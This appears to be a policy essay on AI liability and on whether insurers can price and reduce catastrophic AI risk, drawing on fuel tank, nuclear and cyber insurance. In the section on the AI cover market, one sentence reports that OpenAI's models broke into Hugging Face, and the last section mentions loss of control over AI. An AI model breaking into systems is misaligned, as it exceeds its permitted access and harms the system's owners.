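Congress could limit verifiers' liability without removing it. German law caps what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence at €16 million. A cap of five times the yearly fee would limit the liability of an AI verifier paid $15 million a year to $75 million. That would compensate few victims of a catastrophe, but it would be a large loss for a specialist firm, and a large group could plan for it. The cap could apply only to negligence, so a verifier that knowingly misreported a danger would owe the full amount, including for damage to property.

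## Whether insurers can price and reduce catastrophic AI risk

Weil expects insurers to take AI safety seriously because they would have to pay for a disaster. But an insurer can protect itself by raising its prices, excluding the risk from its policies or hiring better lawyers, and none of these makes a disaster less likely.

### Does insurance make anyone safer?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers could create better incentives for safety than governments do. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals. Once it has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid on any claim it prevents. Unlike an agency, an insurer pays for misjudging a risk, and it goes out of business if it keeps doing so.

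Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of the article, gives the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. Lojack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so owners buy fewer transmitters than would be best for everyone. An insurer that covers many of those cars gains from the wider protection, and insurers often take 20% off the premium of owners who install a transmitter.

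Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that insurers seldom reduce risk below what it would be without insurance. In their view, inspections and refused claims mostly serve to offset some of the moral hazard that insurance creates. Competition discourages insurers from doing more. As Trout explains their argument, if an insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival that paid nothing can then offer the factory a lower premium.

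Trout's review of the research cites several studies that support the sceptics. One found strong evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful. Another found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits rather than running a fair workplace. Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat suggest in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that insurers may even benefit from prolonging a danger, since ransom insurance makes kidnapping more profitable and more kidnapping increases demand for insurance. Trout replies that kidnap insurers have worked hard to avoid encouraging kidnappers.

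Some of the best evidence for Ben-Shahar and Logue's view comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each created a state fund to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks. Every owner paid the same small fee, however old the tank. Michigan's fund became insolvent, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy commercial insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) found that the switch cut leaks by more than 20%, preventing more than 3,000 over eight years.

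Annual leaks per 100 sites fell from 6.51 to 2.56 in Michigan and from 5.23 to 2.82 in Illinois, partly because federal rules were phasing out the worst tanks. But Michigan's owners also had a financial reason to choose safer tanks. Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* cites one insurer that charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, a double wall saved more than $5,300 in premiums and cost at most about $3,000 extra.

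The study compares insurance that charges for risk with insurance that doesn't, so it doesn't test Abraham and Schwarcz's doubt that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. Trout sees a wider pattern in which insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes makes companies more careless, while insurance against major spills and tank leaks seems to reduce harm. The evidence for this pattern includes the tank research itself.

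### What insurers need in order to reduce harm

The tank insurers had three advantages. They had good data, because owners faced fines of $11,000 a day for not reporting a leak and state inspectors looked for hidden leaks. They could influence their customers, because a tank's age and construction were easy to check and price. They also bore most of the loss, since policies covered at least $1 million per leak and an average clean-up cost $125,000.

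Insurers can sometimes price a risk without much data if they study how accidents happen. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Trout writes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right. An official 1975 study put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000. The comparison may be unfair to the study if the insurers' "serious incidents" included events milder than a meltdown, but it suggests that a company with its own money at stake can make a useful estimate from very little experience.

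Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't considered. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Some of these insurers thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts read the policies differently.

Insurers also need the law to make their customers pay for harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on advice prepared for the state, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. If a developer owes nothing after a disaster, its liability insurer owes nothing either and has no reason to ask for safeguards.

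### Two decades of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, because it also covers a fast-changing technology and losses that companies would rather hide. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurance did little to reduce customers' risk.

They blame a lack of data. The law required companies to disclose breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so insurers didn't know how often those attacks happened or what they cost. Insurers also judged security by long questionnaires, which often failed to show whether a company had set up its defences properly. Brokers and customers resisted anything more intrusive, and an insurer that insisted on it could lose the business.

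Most insurers therefore based their prices on a company's revenue and industry. Suppose a company could spend $50,000 a year on better security and prevent $80,000 a year in insured losses. If its premium depends only on revenue, the insurer saves $80,000 and the company is $50,000 worse off. The company will buy the better security only if it expects to avoid more than $50,000 a year in losses that its policy doesn't cover.

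Cyber insurers did promote some precautions. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their caution with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, standard practice. Trout adds that insurers now widely require it, and that some continuously scan customers' systems instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. These are improvements, but it is hard to tell how many attacks they prevented. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers' records often omit which defences a victim had in place, because the lawyers insurers send after an attack don't want to create evidence for a lawsuit.

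Cyber insurance has nevertheless been profitable. In 2017, the year of the destructive NotPetya attack, insurers paid out 32.4% of the premiums they collected, below their usual target of 40% to 60%. Claims later jumped, and premiums doubled or tripled for many customers. Trout attributes the jump mainly to the pandemic, when companies hurriedly moved to remote work. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019, before the pandemic, and see it as evidence that insurers failed to anticipate a change in attackers' methods.

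An insurer can make money by charging the right average price even if no customer becomes safer. Trout argues that average prices still help, because a developer that pays more as it grows has a reason to expand more slowly. That might slow a race between developers, but it wouldn't reward developers for being more careful.

### The market for AI cover in 2025 and 2026

By mid-2026 many large insurers were preparing to exclude AI from their standard policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers asked state regulators for permission to do this in 2026, and that regulators had approved more than 80% of those requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover because somebody wrongly accused it of using AI. Insurers may not use the exclusions they request, however,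 and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own.

Insurers in a small specialty market sell policies made for AI. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with a customer and pays if the AI system does worse. Armilla AI covers failures such as false answers, up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million in coverage. Its customers include ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents.

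Much of the risk from AI agents still falls under older policies whose prices don't reflect it. A July 2026 report by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI put the share at more than 90%. AIUC gains if companies replace that cover with its own, but other insurers evidently see a problem too. On 10 July the organisation that drafts standard wording for American insurers said it was writing exclusions for AI agents. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Some victims of such a break-in may not be covered, because their cyber policies cover unauthorised acts by a "user", who must be an employee or contractor.

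The companies that build frontier models can't buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, while Anthropic's copyright settlement alone cost $1.5 billion. Insurers' reluctance has not stopped either company from releasing models, though CSIS argues that for many businesses, having no insurance amounts to a ban. That may be true of a hospital or a builder.

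According to CSIS, insurers' main difficulty is that they can't see what they would be covering. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion, because insurers collected little data on how customers used AI. The most dangerous models can be the hardest to examine. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because developers limited access and public tests had become too easy.

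Past claims give insurers little help in pricing AI risk because the losses vary so widely. False content that AI systems presented as fact has cost companies anything from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada owed a customer its chatbot had misled, to many millions. CSIS proposes that insurers get the missing information from licensed verifiers, but insurers would then be exposed to the verifiers' errors and conflicts of interest.

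### A $100 billion loss and a $1 billion policy

Even an insurer with perfect information would have little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Take again the developer with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion in damage, for which full cover would have a pure premium of $100 million. If its policy pays no more than $1 billion, the pure premium falls to

$1 billion × 1/1,000 = $1 million per year

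The $20 million safeguard that halves the chance of disaster would still prevent $50 million a year in expected damage, but it would lower this premium by only $0.5 million because the insurer bears 1% of the loss.

The insurer has even less incentive to limit the damage once a disaster begins. A tested shutdown plan that could hold the loss to $10 billion would save the public an average of $90 million a year but save the insurer nothing, because the insurer would owe $1 billion either way.

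Real premiums would be higher, which might give the developer more reason to pay for the safeguard. If an insurer charged 6% to 10% of the policy limit, as Trout expects for smaller policies, $1 billion of cover would cost $60 million to $100 million a year. Halving that premium would save the developer at least $30 million, more than the safeguard costs. But most of the premium would reflect the insurer's uncertainty about the risk. The insurer would halve it only if it believed the safeguard had halved the risk, and AI insurers mostly lack the evidence to judge that.

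An insurer may also do more to reduce risk than its expected loss suggests, because a single $1 billion claim could ruin it. Trout's industry contacts say policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. However, a large insurer could share the policy with others, leaving each insurer with less at stake and less reason to inspect the developer closely.

Weil answers that precautions against ordinary losses also prevent extreme ones, which works if the two have the same cause. Suppose poor security also gives the developer a 1 in 10 chance each year of losing $500 million to theft, which adds $50 million to the pure premium. A safeguard that halved both dangers would save $25.5 million a year, enough to pay for itself. Protection against theft may well fit this pattern, but it is harder to identify frequent, insured losses that would lead a developer to stop its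 model from helping with a biological attack.

### When everyone claims at once

Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $5 million through a fault in its AI system. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $50 million. If the faults are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is less than 1 in 500, so $100 million will nearly always be enough to pay the year's claims.

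Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, which has a 1% chance per year of failing for all of them. The average loss is still $50 million a year, but it comes as a single $5 billion loss about once a century. If investors want an extra 5% a year on money they set aside for claims, the reserve costs $5 million a year in the first case and $250 million in the second. The cost of covering each company rises from about $55,000 a year to $300,000, although no company has become more likely to suffer a loss.

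CSIS seems to overstate the difference between AI and cyber risk in this respect. It thinks AI is worse because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But Schwarcz and Wolff point out that cyber insurers also fear a failure of Windows or a major cloud provider, and a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted companies around the world in 2024. Estimates of insurers' losses from the update range from $400 million to $1.5 billion, while Trout puts the total cost in the tens of billions, so most of the loss fell on people and companies without cover for it.

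The developer of a faulty model might pay its customers very little. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. A customer that paid $200,000 in that period and lost $5 million could usually recover no more than 4% of its loss. These contracts don't bind outsiders, who can still sue, but they greatly reduce what the developer's insurer might have to pay when a model fails for thousands of customers.

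### Harms that never become claims

Some victims will never know they have a claim against the developer. Schwarcz and Wolff note that if a criminal uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write code to exploit it, neither the hospital nor its insurer may learn that a model was involved. The hospital's insurer would then pay for the damage instead of the developer's. Harm that appears slowly poses a similar problem. Asbestos made people ill decades after they inhaled it, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed.

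Other harms are too large for anyone to pay. In *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, published in Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, the damages would be $10 trillion, and a $1 billion policy would cover 0.01% of them. The developer would go bankrupt long before damages reached that level, so neither it nor its insurer would have a financial reason to care whether one million or two million people died.

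### How far the remedies reach

The table applies the main remedies to the $100 billion example. It shows how much the $20 million safeguard would save a developer each year in pure premiums and government fees.

| Arrangement | Saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|
| $1 billion policy | $0.5 million |
| Law requires a $2 billion policy | $1 million |
| $1 billion policy, and the state covers the other $99 billion for a flat fee | $0.5 million |
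| $1 billion policy, and the state covers the rest for a fee based on risk | $50 million |
| $1 billion policy that also covers damages for near misses, with 10 near misses per catastrophe | About $5 million |
| The same, with 100 near misses per catastrophe | About $50 million |

Requiring more insurance barely changes the incentive unless the law requires tens of billions of dollars of cover, which nobody sells. Trout's version of the mandate could still be useful because it would stop insurers from excluding the worst events and make at least one of them study how those events might happen.

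A state backstop closes the gap only if its price depends on risk. Michigan's fund charged careful and careless tank owners the same fee, couldn't pay for all the leaks, and closed. A government that copied it for AI would protect victims but give developers less reason to be careful. How well a risk-based fee works depends on how well the government estimates the risk. If officials thought the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the safeguard would save the developer only about $5 million in fees, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Insurers could not correct the estimate with much confidence because they would face the same uncertainty.

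Damages for near misses could turn a rare disaster into a series of smaller claims, which are more familiar to insurers. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, the developer has a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss each year. A court that set damages in proportion to the danger would award $1 billion for each near miss, and the policy could cover that in full if the law allowed it. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, the right award would be $10 billion, and the insurer would again bear a small part of it. The true ratio is still unknown and probably differs between, say, computer break-ins and biological attacks.

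### Which AI risks insurers can handle

Self-driving car crashes are well suited to insurance because they are visible and fairly frequent, and one policy can cover most of the damage. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt AI insurance in general but expect insurers to predict these crashes reasonably well. Insurers can also cover errors by an AI system that does one measurable job, if they can test it first. Munich Re has tested and insured a tool that screens mortgage applications.

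Break-ins and costly mistakes by AI agents could become insurable within a few years, at least when each affects only a few companies, but insurers would need to hear about far more of them. CSIS wants a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's reporting system, and Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require reports instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. The United States took more than two decades to move towards compulsory reporting of major cyberattacks, and Schwarcz and Wolff think the delay left insurers knowing much less than they could have about which defences work.

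If one model fails for thousands of businesses at once, private insurers can pay for a first layer of the damage, but a government would probably have to cover the rest. Better data would make that first layer cheaper to insure, but the businesses' losses would still be correlated.

For mass-casualty attacks and loss of control over AI, insurers can pay victims some money and perhaps carry out useful inspections. But with policies of today's size, they would bear too small a share of the loss to keep the risk within a government limit. More incident reports would help less here, because the harm insurers most need to understand is too severe for a society to learn about through repeated experience.
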